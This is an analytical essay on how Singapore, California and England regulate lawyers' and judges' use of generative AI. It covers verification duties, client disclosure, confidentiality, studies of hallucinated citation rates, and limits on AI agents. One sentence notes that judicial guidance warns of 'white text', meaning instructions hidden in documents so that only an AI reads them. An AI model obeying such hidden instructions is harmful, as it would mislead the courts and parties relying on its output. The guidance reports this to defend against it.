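Singapore's Ministry of Law released a draft *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2025) for comment throughout September 2025 and published the final *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector* (2026) on 6 March 2026. In its announcement, *Launch of Guide for Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Sector* (2026), the ministry reported feedback from more than 20 respondents, including law firms, in-house lawyers, academics and legal technology companies.

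The most important change is in how much AI output lawyers must check. The draft required a "lawyer-in-the-loop" to review, analyse and verify all of it before use. The final guide calls for "necessary and proportionate human oversight". Output must still be correct and fit for purpose, but the amount of checking depends on the risk. For riskier work, a legal professional reviews the output before it goes into the work product. For lower-risk tasks with easily reversed results, supervisors can make spot checks or use "structured sampling". The solicitor who checked ten of 300 contract summaries would not have followed the draft. Under the final guide she could at least argue that she had sampled, though a missed clause in a company purchase is neither low-risk nor easy to reverse.

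The ministry also rewrote the situations in which lawyers should consider telling clients about AI. The draft listed two, AI use that might materially affect the representation, including its cost, and data handling that might conflict with the client's wishes. The final guide lists three, because it treats cost separately. It also replaces the vague test of material effect with substantial use of AI in producing the work. The ministry slightly softened its advice on free chatbots, from leaving confidential information out to avoiding its use and anonymising it when lawyers must use it.

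The ministry did not link any of these changes to a particular respondent, so a lawyer cannot tell who asked for sampling or why the ministry agreed. She also cannot appeal against the guide. Unlike the ABA committee, the ministry answers to Parliament for its guidance, but parliaments rarely debate details such as how many contract summaries a solicitor should read.

### California's guidance, conduct rules and statute

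In May 2023 the chair of California's State Bar, the public agency that licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, asked its ethics committee how to regulate generative AI. The committee could recommend guidance, an advisory opinion or changes to the conduct rules, according to a memo reproduced in *California State Bar recommendation use of generative AI*. It chose practical guidance, which came out that November with a request that lawyers read it as "guiding principles rather than as 'best practices.'"

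On 22 August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving those principles into the comments on the conduct rules, the official notes that explain how each rule applies. The court said it wanted to make sure that lawyers across the state knew about the guidance. It also asked the State Bar to consider adding advice on AI agents. The same court must approve any change to the rules or their comments.

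The ethics committee reconvened a working group, added outside experts and watched live demonstrations of AI agents. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) sets out the first result, a rewritten guidance document with every change marked. Lawyers now "must", rather than "should", understand the technology's risks. The 2023 text was meant to show lawyers how to act consistently with their obligations, while the new one outlines "the ethical duties required". It also forbids lawyers to let AI systems file documents or communicate with a court on their own. The State Bar's trustees approved it in May 2026 and withdrew the old version. A lawyer could still argue that the document binds nobody, but the drafters removed the sentence about guiding principles, which would have helped her most.

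The working group also produced a set of comments on six conduct rules, and the public had a formal say in these. The ethics committee approved a first draft on 13 March, took public comments until 4 May, and published a revision in June for another 45 days of public comment. Both notices are titled *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (State Bar of California, 2026), and the June notice lists what changed.

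| Rule | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (1.1) | Independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output | Exercise professional judgment over all aspects of the use, including inputs and outputs, and verify authorities cited to clients or other parties |
| Communication (1.4) | Inform the client when AI use presents a significant risk or materially affects the scope, cost, manner or decision-making of the representation | Evaluate throughout the representation what the client needs to know, given the circumstances |
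| Confidentiality (1.6) | Do not expose client information where this creates a material risk of misuse | The same, for a substantial risk, considering data retention, model training, security and access |
| Candour to the court (3.3) | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and that none is fabricated, misstated or out of context | No change |

The proposals on supervision, rules 5.1 and 5.3, also stayed the same.

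LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) shows in its title how readers interpreted the March comment on competence. A lawyer who had AI sort ten thousand documents would have had to verify ten thousand decisions. The June version explicitly requires verification only of cited authorities, which can be checked definitively by looking them up, and leaves the rest to professional judgment. Yet Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the June version as broadening the competence requirements, which is also fair because lawyers must now think about what they put into the tool as well as what comes out.

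In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, objected that the new wording, "all aspects", might oblige lawyers to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can inspect. If read to mean only the final output, he added, it would demand too little of someone using an agent. He proposed limiting the duty to material aspects and matching the review to the risk, which is close to the position Singapore's ministry settled on. He also asked the committee to require lawyers to tell clients when AI use presents a significant risk or materially affects the representation, which is almost exactly the wording the committee had deleted in June.

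The legislature passed Senate Bill 574 while the committee was consulting. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids any court filing to contain a citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified". An earlier version also required lawyers to have read the cases. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI outputs in general, so the statute restores a weaker form of the duty that the ethics committee had just removed. They must also disclose generative AI use to the court for every document they submit, a requirement that English and federal appellate rule-makers both considered and declined to impose on lawyers' arguments.

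A third comment round on the conduct rules closes on 12 January 2027, eleven days after the statute takes effect. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* describes the round in the same general sentence as the earlier ones, so a lawyer has to compare the proposal with the June text to learn what changed. The statute is a likely reason for the new round, since Morris had already warned that lawyers would have to reconcile several differently worded duties to verify. The text must then go to the trustees and the Supreme Court, in that order.

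### Is advice followed by case law an accountable route?

Most AI guidance never goes through anything like this. A body publishes advice, and judges later adopt parts of it. The case for calling that accountable has five steps:

1. People who know the profession write the advice and publish it.
2. Advice binds nobody, so a mistake in it does no harm until a court adopts it.
3. A court adopts it only in a real dispute, where the lawyer it would hurt can argue against it.
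4. The judge gives public reasons, and a higher court can correct them.
5. By the time a passage binds anyone, an accountable official has therefore tested it, and lawyers could have read it beforehand.

This argument has considerable merit. Judges see what went wrong in a particular case, which a committee writing in advance cannot. In *Cassata*, Judge Kevins used an ethics opinion to clear a lawyer of dishonesty. On this view, a short committee process might also be tolerable because the real scrutiny comes later.

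But advice can also take effect through insurers' questions and private settlements, where it never gets the scrutiny that the argument promises.

Courts also hear little argument about whether the guidance is right. In the decisions discussed here, lawyers denied using AI, blamed a junior or apologised. Abhishek Kumar argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to foreign lawyers but, as far as the judgments show, nobody argued that any of the guidance was mistaken. A lawyer asking for leniency has little to gain by attacking the advice she failed to follow, and her opponent has no reason to defend its details.

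Judges also choose which text to cite, and no rule governs the choice. The assistant registrar in *Tajudin* put the Singapore courts' guide ahead of provisions that certainly bind lawyers. The choice matters mainly when the documents disagree, as they do on whether a lawyer may check only a sample of contract summaries. Opinion 512 approves of this in some cases, while California's 2026 guidance says lawyers remain responsible for reviewing all outputs. A judge could cite either document without having to explain why she left out the other.

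Appeals are a weak safeguard when the sums are this small. It isn't worth appealing an order to pay S$800, and American appeal courts have reviewed Rule 11 sanctions only for abuse of discretion since *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990). Even a successful appeal would correct only the decision, and the guidance would stay on the website until its publisher chose to change it.

Fair notice is the most serious difficulty. A court that adopts a standard in a judgment applies it to conduct that has already happened. Negligence law has always worked this way, and the owners of the *T.J. Hooper* learned in 1932 that their tugs should have had working radios in 1928. That is easier to accept when a court is deciding who bears a loss than when the state is punishing a professional. In *In re Ruffalo* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer facing disbarment must know the charge before the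 proceedings begin. Justice White, concurring in the result, thought that a court should not disbar a lawyer after the fact for conduct if responsible lawyers would disagree about whether it was proper.

White's test works well for AI. No responsible lawyer defends citing cases that do not exist, so a lawyer disciplined for it has no real complaint about lack of notice, even if she had never seen any guidance. But responsible lawyers disagree about how many AI summaries to check or when to tell a client about a tool. *Lnu* is a closer case because the Ninth Circuit used a committee note that came out after the briefs, although the duty to read the cases was already old.

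Commentators disagree about what California's proposed comments would do. According to the Daily Journal's *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*, they create new grounds for sanctioning lawyers. According to Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, they only spell out existing duties. The second view is clearly right for fabricated citations but much harder to believe for "all aspects" of a lawyer's use of technology, and a lawyer would at least want to read those words before a prosecutor used them. California has done better than most at notifying lawyers. The ethics committee emailed every licensed lawyer in the state about AI hallucinations in March 2026 and invited comments, and SB 574 gave lawyers three months to prepare.

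### Litigants without lawyers, small firms and clients

Most people caught citing invented cases have no lawyer, and bar associations don't write for them and rarely hear from them. When Singapore's ministry described the kinds of respondents to its consultation, it mentioned no litigants' group. The State Bar of California accepts comments from anyone, but a tenant defending an eviction is unlikely to be following amendments to lawyers' conduct rules. In England the Civil Justice Council did consult publicly on litigants in person. Carolino reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, has encouraged judges there to use costs orders against people without lawyers who bring what Buckland calls "AI slop" litigation. An invented case wastes the other side's money whether or not the person citing it has a lawyer. But these litigants would be paying for breaching a standard that they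 had no part in writing and may never have seen. Unlike an ethics opinion, a warning on the court's filing form would reach them.

SB 574 is more lenient toward litigants without lawyers, perhaps unintentionally. Its ban on unverified citations refers to the lawyer responsible for the filing. These litigants still certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that their legal arguments are sound.

Small firms have a different problem, which is cost. Under SB 574, lawyers may enter nonpublic information only into systems that restrict access to people they have authorised. The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, thinks this may rule out some consumer tools. A sole practitioner may then lose the only tool she uses, while a large firm already pays for a secure product. Drafters have made some allowance for this. California's 2023 guidance told lawyers they should consult IT or cybersecurity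 experts, but under the 2026 version, reasonable care may require this, depending on the circumstances. After its consultation, Singapore's ministry added a sample internal policy and sample clauses for engagement letters, and said it wanted to support smaller practices better.

Much of the guidance is supposed to protect clients, but they have had the least influence on it. In California they lost the March draft's clearest promise, that lawyers would tell them when AI materially affected their case. The legislature heard from a wider range of people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) lists a privacy group, a trade union and a technology campaign group as supporters. The privacy group, Oakland Privacy, argued that consent counts for little because people in a lawsuit are under some coercion. The enacted confidentiality rule has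 no exception for client consent. The State Bar's guidance, approved four months earlier, lets lawyers put confidential information into a risky tool with informed client consent, so from January a lawyer who relies on that permission may be breaking the law.

### Vendors who comment

Companies that sell AI to lawyers know more about its failures than most committees do, so committees should consult them. But these companies also have a financial interest in the rules. A duty to check every citation creates demand for software that checks citations, and a rule that treated specialist tools more leniently would be worth a lot to their makers. *Comments on California's proposed AI rule*, published by the legal research company Midpage, discusses the comment on candour and predicts that the State Bar's decision will influence other courts and regulators. The ethics committee made no change to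 that comment in June.

Vendors were more visible in the text of Singapore's guidance. The table of uses in the September draft listed about a dozen example products, with links to most of their makers' websites. The ministry dropped the list from the final version, though the guide still names several of the products as examples for firms at different stages of adoption. Both versions disclaim any endorsement. The ministry also added a paragraph to the final guide stating that technology providers are responsible for offering secure products, while users "bear the ultimate responsibility" for choosing suitable ones. A footnote refers readers to Google Cloud's description of how it shares responsibility with its customers. This division suits vendors, but it also follows from the conduct rules, which bind lawyers and not software companies.

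The American Arbitration Association, which offers an "AI Arbitrator" that can generate decisions in construction disputes, opposed SB 574 unless the legislature amended it. In June the bill had a long list of duties for arbitrators. The enacted text has two: not to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and not to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties first. The ban on delegation, the part most awkward for an AI arbitrator, was in both versions. The association's opposition may not be why the list was shortened, because the committee's analyst had already pointed out that much of it repeated that ban in different words.

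### Judges who use AI

Judges who decide whether a lawyer used AI carelessly are starting to use it too. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk from Learned Hand, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Assembly committee counts active pilots in at least nine other states. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders and later told a Senate committee chairman that their staff had used AI.

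The Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes rules for the state's courts, advises in a standard that judges using generative AI in their decisions "should" keep confidential information out of public systems, take reasonable steps to verify the output, and consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public. The legislature's SB 574 turns much of that list into duties for lawyers, replacing "should" with "shall", but leaves it advisory for judges.

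In June, amendments to the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI in a ruling, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*. Legislators then agreed to replace this with a review of the judges' standard every two years. The enacted version drops the two-year interval and requires the Judicial Council only to revisit the standard publicly and revise it as necessary.

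There are reasons to treat judges differently from lawyers. Judges publish their reasons, a higher court can reverse them, and they have no client to tempt them to mislead anyone. A fake authority is also easier for the losing side to find in a judgment than in a confidential memo. But an appeal court can only correct an error that someone notices, and a judge's summary of the evidence can be subtly wrong without containing a false citation. From January, California lawyers will have to tell the court about any generative AI used to prepare a brief, but a judge who reads the brief alongside an AI clerk's summary will not have to disclose the summary to the lawyers.

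## Whether the standards can change as AI changes

Most publishers of AI guidance revise it only when they choose to, although the tools have changed many times since the first documents came out in 2023. California's Judicial Council is an exception, because it must now revisit its AI standard for judges. The harm an old document does depends on which of its statements are duties and which describe the technology.

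The duty not to mislead a court does not depend on any technology, so it would still apply if chatbots stopped inventing cases. In *Ayinde*, Sharp mentions a barrister who, without using AI, got another person to put a fake authority before a court. He went to prison for 12 months and lost his right to practise in 2008.

A description of the technology in guidance can become false as AI changes, without any court or committee acting. For example, in December 2023 the judiciary of England and Wales told its judges that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", which was a claim about the products available at the time.

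Most practical instructions combine a duty with a description of how AI behaves. For example, lawyers must look up every case a chatbot supplies because they must not put false law before a court and chatbots often invent law. If chatbots stopped inventing law, the instruction would require more work than the duty needs. An instruction can also be too lax. The American Bar Association's committee assumed in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers could sometimes check specialist tools less. If those tools are worse than the committee thought, lawyers who follow the opinion will check too little.

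### The revisions so far

| Document | Version | Months since the previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for judges, England and Wales | 12 December 2023 | – | – |
| | 14 April 2025 | 16 | Introduces a private AI tool; defines AI agents |
| | 8 October 2025 | 6 | Judges must always read the underlying documents; warns of hidden text |
| Bar Council guidance | January 2024 | – | – |
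| | November 2025 | 22 | Covers specialist legal tools; makes verification "mandatory" |
| State Bar of California guidance | November 2023 | – | – |
| | May 2026 | 30 | Adds rules for AI agents; drops the duty to anonymise |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | 29 July 2024 | – | Apparently unrevised after 28 months |

The four replacements took 18.5 months on average. Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users between late 2023 and late 2025, so OpenAI changed the default at least seven times in about the time the Bar Council took to revise its advice once.

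The judges' guidance has changed most often. The first edition, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), told judges to assume that any AI tool could make public anything they typed into it, because the courts had no secure tool of their own. By April 2025 judges had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary narrowed the warning to public tools. It left other passages unchanged, and the April edition still gave Google's Bard chatbot as an example more than a year after Google had renamed it Gemini.

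The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary corrected the name in the October 2025 edition and added a warning about "white text", meaning instructions hidden in a document so that only a computer reads them. The edition came out on 31 October, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*.

Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* (2025) describes the Bar Council's revised AI guidance. The Bar Council now calls general-purpose models unreliable for "source-based" research, and is milder about specialist legal tools. It also concedes that nobody has tested language models long enough to know which legal tasks suit them. That statement will probably stay accurate for longer than a firm judgment about those tasks would have.

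California waited the longest and made the largest changes. The redline in Mohebbi and Brewer shows that the State Bar deleted a flat instruction to anonymise client information, along with advice against relying on AI so heavily that it hinders the critical analysis fostered by traditional research and writing. In the new version, the State Bar tells lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates and model changes alter what it can do and where it fails. This keeps the guidance current for longer, but it passes the work of updating to lawyers, and a sole practitioner is badly placed to evaluate a new model every few months.

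The ABA committee does not seem to have revised Opinion 512. In 2026 critics were attacking its original passage on reduced checking, and none of the later decisions or guidance discussed here mentions a revision. The Bar Standards Board had published only a blog post on AI when Sharp quoted it. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* reports that the regulator issued further guidance on 18 May 2026, 31 months after that post.

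### What happened to one sentence

The statement that "the current public AI chatbots" do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning appears word for word in all three editions of the judges' guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, gives October 2025 as the date of the guidance's latest update, so judges are still working from a sentence that is almost three years old.

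The word "current" makes this odd, because it referred to the chatbots available in December 2023 and then, in October 2025, to their successors. Either the drafters considered the newer models and reached the same view, or they left the sentence alone, as they had left the reference to Bard. The guidance cites no evidence for the claim in any edition. The same page lists signs that a party has used AI, including content that at least superficially appears "highly persuasive and well written" but contains obvious errors. The two statements are compatible only if "convincing" means convincing to someone who has checked the content.

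Sharp quoted the sentence in June 2025, less than eight weeks after the April edition came out. She also made her own finding that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". The rest of her description is weaker: such tools *can* give plausible answers that are wrong, and *may* cite sources that do not exist. These statements would be true even of a chatbot that invented one case in ten thousand, so they will rarely go out of date, but they give a lawyer very little idea of how often to expect a problem. The categorical finding is more informative, but better tools could more easily make it false.

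Its evidence was an appendix of court cases in which AI produced false material. These cases prove that the tools fail, but they can't show how often, because accurate research doesn't lead to a sanctions hearing.

In the appendix, Sharp's court also rejected a tax tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the risk by asking the tool not to answer when unsure. O'Mahony, a barrister who sits on the Bar Council's Regulatory Review Panel, quotes this criticism approvingly in a blog post on the case. Later evidence supports the court's view. Demir cites a study in which researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most models produced an argument anyway.

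In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) ("UK" stands for an anonymous appellant), three immigration judges set out Sharp's finding on freely available tools as context for their decision, which they signed in November 2025, five months after *Ayinde*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) still reproduced the passage the following June, without discussing whether it remained accurate.

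Judge Mullen took another approach in the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the case in which the large firm Pinsent Masons put an invented insolvency rule before the court. He declined to repeat Sharp's words. According to Mondaq, he concluded instead that lawyers answer for whatever they produce and may not hand over their research or reasoning to a machine. This conclusion is about lawyers, so improvements in the tools cannot disprove it, which is mostly a strength. But if a later court took it literally, a lawyer who let a research tool search for cases and then read every case it found might be in breach, however well the tool worked.

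Courts abroad that borrowed from *Ayinde* have mainly taken the parts about duties, so the judges who have repeated its passage about what chatbots can do are mostly in England.

### Error rates since 2023

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether invented citations are becoming rarer. They gave the eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings in which courts had found hallucinations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case.

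Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, and the rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant increase over the August 2024 release of GPT-4o (p = 0.001).

These percentages are small per citation but add up over a whole brief. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at the mid-2024 rate and about a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

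The study probably understates the problem, because it did not count real cases cited for points they do not support. It may also overstate how often a careful lawyer would encounter the problem, since the researchers used whatever model free users got by default, and their requests resembled ones that had already gone wrong. It ended a year ago, so it does not cover the models of 2026. Its results do refute the assumption that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last.

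Demir's experiment reaches October 2026, but it measures whether a model picks the right holding from a list. When the correct holding was available, GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, chose it 67.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 88.2% of the time. When the correct holding was removed, GPT-4o-mini picked a wrong one in 85.6% of cases and Gemini in 37.8%. The improvement was large but not uniform. The other four generative models, three of which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, picked a wrong holding in 62% to 81% of those cases. Stronger models on higher settings would very likely do better.

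Specialist tools are harder to assess because the best-known evaluation of them is two years old. Individual failures continue, and *Cork v Smith* is the most instructive because the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026) traces the invented rule to the firm's internal AI system.

An insolvency practitioner was moving firms, and Pinsent Masons made a routine application to the court to transfer his cases to a colleague. Mullen asked what power he had to release a departing liquidator from liability. The firm replied with an italicised quotation of rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, which appeared to give him that power. He wrote that he was "taken aback", since he knew that chapter of the rules and had never noticed such a provision. He looked the rule up on the government's free legislation website and found that it concerned something else.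 The firm then said it had not intended the wording as a direct quotation, which he found impossible to accept. Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* adds that the AI had repeatedly warned the junior lawyer who used it.

A falling rate of invented cases would not show whether chatbots can analyse law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should ask whether an authority justifies the claim made from it. They imagine someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A chatbot that answers yes can cite a real rule about appeal deadlines, but another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The failures they list include relying on law from the wrong jurisdiction, relying on law that a legislature has since amended, and treating a dissenting opinion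 as binding. They tested their scoring method on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so the paper gives no error rate for any product.

On this evidence, Sharp's finding on free tools is still a sound warning against unchecked research, at least for data up to late 2025. But the judges' sentence about analysis and reasoning does not describe the public chatbots of December 2026. These chatbots' legal arguments are often good, and when they are wrong, a trained reader needs some time to find the error. Telling judges this would be more useful than the guidance's warning, which suggests that bad AI analysis will look bad.

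### The lock-in argument

According to the lock-in argument, letting guidance harden into a standard of care is a mistake even if the guidance was right when it was issued. The earliest guidance describes the earliest tools. Courts quote it, and their judgments stand after the committee has rewritten its advice. Lawyers who fear sanctions then keep using methods that suited the tools of 2023 and avoid better ones. Each step of this argument is partly true, but each has a different weakness.

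Some of the early guidance is clearly based on early tools. The October 2025 edition of the judges' guidance still says that public chatbots do not provide answers from authoritative databases and that their view of the law is often based heavily on American material. Both statements date from 2023, before web search became an ordinary feature of chatbots. But these passages are a small part of the document. Even if the guidance made no claims about what AI can do, judges would still have to check facts before relying on them, keep private information out of public tools and take responsibility for their judgments.

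Sharp and other judges have quoted the guidance, but neither its sentence about analysis nor her own finding on free tools determined what happened to Forey or Hussain, who had put false cases before a court without checking them. They would have been in the same position if ChatGPT had been right 99 times out of 100. The Upper Tribunal also used her finding as background. Courts have not yet punished anyone for relying on AI research that turned out to be correct, and only a decision of that kind would give the claim about AI's reliability any legal effect.

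In English law, later courts must follow the legal rule on which a decision rests, but they need not follow an earlier judge's finding about what a piece of software could do in June 2025. A judge in 2027 who heard expert evidence about a newer model could reach a different view. In practice nobody is likely to bring that evidence, so old findings can persist. A lawyer who has just cited an invented case is poorly placed to argue that chatbots are reliable, and a lawyer whose AI research was accurate has no reason to be at a hearing about it.

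The judiciary has not revised the sentence in the judges' guidance, though, so whether *Ayinde* would outlast a revision remains untested. The drafters could have changed the sentence in April 2025 or in October. Had they changed it in April, Sharp would have quoted the new version.

Guidance could lead lawyers to avoid better methods, but no one seems to have measured whether it does. Lawyers are not avoiding AI overall, since the share of legal professionals using generative AI more than doubled in a year, by one industry count. Any effect must therefore be on particular methods. The most likely example is Singapore's rule against checking one AI tool with another, because a model that can search a legal database is a useful second check. A cautious Singapore firm might not buy such a checker, although the guide doesn't stop it from running one before a lawyer reads the cases.

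An outdated reassurance can also do more harm than an outdated warning. If the judges' guidance is too pessimistic, a judge spends an extra hour on work that a chatbot could have done, while a client can lose a case if Opinion 512 is too optimistic about legal tools. The lock-in argument is usually about outdated warnings, but the ABA committee's reassurance has gone longer without revision than any version of the English warnings did.

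To keep factual claims up to date, O'Mahony suggests that a qualified body, independent of technology firms, assess each AI tool that lawyers may use and explain its capacities and risks. Judges could then cite a finding about a named product instead of a general remark about chatbots. But the body would have to work quickly. Demir reports that a company called TypeSafe released the first decision model in September 2026. By late October a community index was tracking more than 170 of them. If the assessor took as long as the Bar Council did to revise its advice, its reports would cover products that were no longer in use.

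### The line between public and private tools

The distinction between public and private tools began as a rule about confidentiality. Lawyers and judges should keep client information out of free chatbots because anything typed into one might reach its maker or other users. Clients will still need confidentiality as AI changes, but the rule's assumption about how chatbots handle data is already shaky. The October 2025 guidance for judges says that public chatbots remember every question and can use the information to answer other people, but its next paragraph describes a setting that should stop the maker from training on it.

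The Upper Tribunal has now given the line legal consequences. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that one of the lawyers before the tribunal had uploaded Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients, and later accepted that this was a data breach. Mondaq reports the tribunal's observation that uploading confidential documents into an open AI tool waives confidentiality and legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with a lawyer from disclosure to an opponent. A client could therefore lose that protection through a solicitor's actions.

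Whether this observation holds up as AI changes depends on how later courts read "open". If they take it to mean any free tool, a paid subscription with poor terms would count as safe and a free one with strict terms would not. If they ask what the provider may do with the documents, the rule can adapt as the technology changes. California's guidance has moved in that direction: lawyers there must find out how a product collects, uses, stores and discloses what they enter, and general assurances in the marketing are not enough.

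The line between public and private tools works much less well as a guide to accuracy, though both the judges' guidance and *Ayinde* also use it that way. Pinsent Masons had a private tool that invented a rule of law. But the guidance criticises the analysis only of *public* chatbots, and Sharp's finding in *Ayinde* concerns *freely available* tools, so a reader could easily conclude that private tools do not have the problem.

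Security rules can make AI tools less accurate. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, have enterprise data protection and have web access disabled. Disabling web access stops a tool from leaking a draft judgment through a search query, but also from looking up a case online. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was much worse at checking citations when it could not search. Unless judges' tools are connected to a legal database inside the secure system, they will be among the least able to check their own output.

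### Human review of every output

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position statement requires the responsible judge to check and approve any AI output used in judicial work. California's 2026 guidance makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. Singapore's ministry, however, has moved towards checking only a sample of outputs in low-risk work.

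The duty of judges and lawyers to remain accountable will last. The requirement that a person read everything may not, because it assumes that AI makes errors often enough to justify the time and produces no more than a person can read. The evidence still supports the requirement for citations. Even when Demir accepted Gemini's answers only if a decision model agreed, the two models together cited a wrong holding on 9.4% of questions, and a lawyer who trusted them would have repeated those errors.

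The same experiment also shows what a more selective rule might look like. The agreement check sent 12.7% of items to a person even though the correct holding was available, compared with 3.0% for Gemini alone. When the system was set to treat a wrong citation as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, wrong citations fell to about 2% or less, but most pairs of models then sent more than half the items to a person. Firms could choose how cautious to make the system, and a regulator could set a minimum. The system would help lawyers decide where to read first, though Demir is explicit that they would still have a duty to read what the brief cites.

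The amount of output is the bigger problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps to check one excerpt from a brief. A brief with 40 excerpts would need about 600 steps, each with a search or conclusion that could be wrong, and nobody will review them all. The judges' statement avoids this problem because it covers only output *used* in judicial work, which a judge can take to mean the agent's final report and not its working. California's wording covers all outputs and decisions, so a lawyer who sensibly reviews only the final report is probably not following it exactly.

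Birss's statement also draws on pilots that tested how much human checking the tools needed when summarising, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies. Presumably a transcript needed less checking than a summary of disputed evidence. If the judiciary published the results, it could replace one rule for every output with different rules for different tasks, and it would have figures to justify changing those rules later.

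### AI as an assistant that never acts alone

Early guidance assumes that a person asks, the software answers, and the person then decides what to do. Sharp's wording requires lawyers to check AI research "before using it", which is impossible once an agent has sent or filed the result on its own.

The December 2023 version of the judges' guidance noted that some AI tools are designed to take actions, and versions since April 2025 have included a definition of an AI agent. None of the rules that follow mentions agents. A judge whose assistant uses an agent to sort the day's applications will find advice on prompts, bias and work devices, but none on what the agent may do without asking.

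This omission matters more than the outdated sentence about analysis, because a reader who notices that chatbots have improved can discount that sentence, while a reader who needs a rule on agents has none to work from. The general duties still apply, so a lawyer who lets an agent file unread work has failed to supervise it, even if no guidance mentions agents. But those duties do not tell a careful lawyer which permissions to give an agent.

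California's rules on AI agents are the most detailed so far. Lawyers must understand when an agent may act without a prompt and which data it can reach. They must limit its access to email, client files and calendars, since an agent with broad access may disclose one client's information in another client's matter. They must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, or communicate with a court on its own. The State Bar also requires lawyers to supervise a system more closely the more autonomy it has, a principle that should still make sense for future agents.

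The specific prohibitions will become outdated sooner, and the one against sending client information outside the firm without human review is already hard to apply. The State Bar gives autonomous client intake as an example of what agents do. An intake agent that asks a caller about an accident and books an appointment sends messages outside the firm, and may well repeat the caller's details back to confirm them. If that counts as an external transmission of client information, somebody at the firm must review each message before it goes out, and the agent has little purpose. If it doesn't, because the caller is not yet a client or supplied the information, a firm might reasonably ask why an agent may not also remind an existing client of a hearing date without review.

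The ban on autonomous filing is easier to defend, because a lawyer needs only a moment to approve a finished brief, and an unwanted filing is hard to undo. It also shows how a prudent rule can come to rest on a factual claim that nobody re-examines. The State Bar has judged that, in 2026, a lawyer's approval makes a filing safer. That is almost certainly right for a brief. But when a firm changes its address in 200 cases, an agent may already make fewer mistakes than a person who clicks "approve" 200 times.
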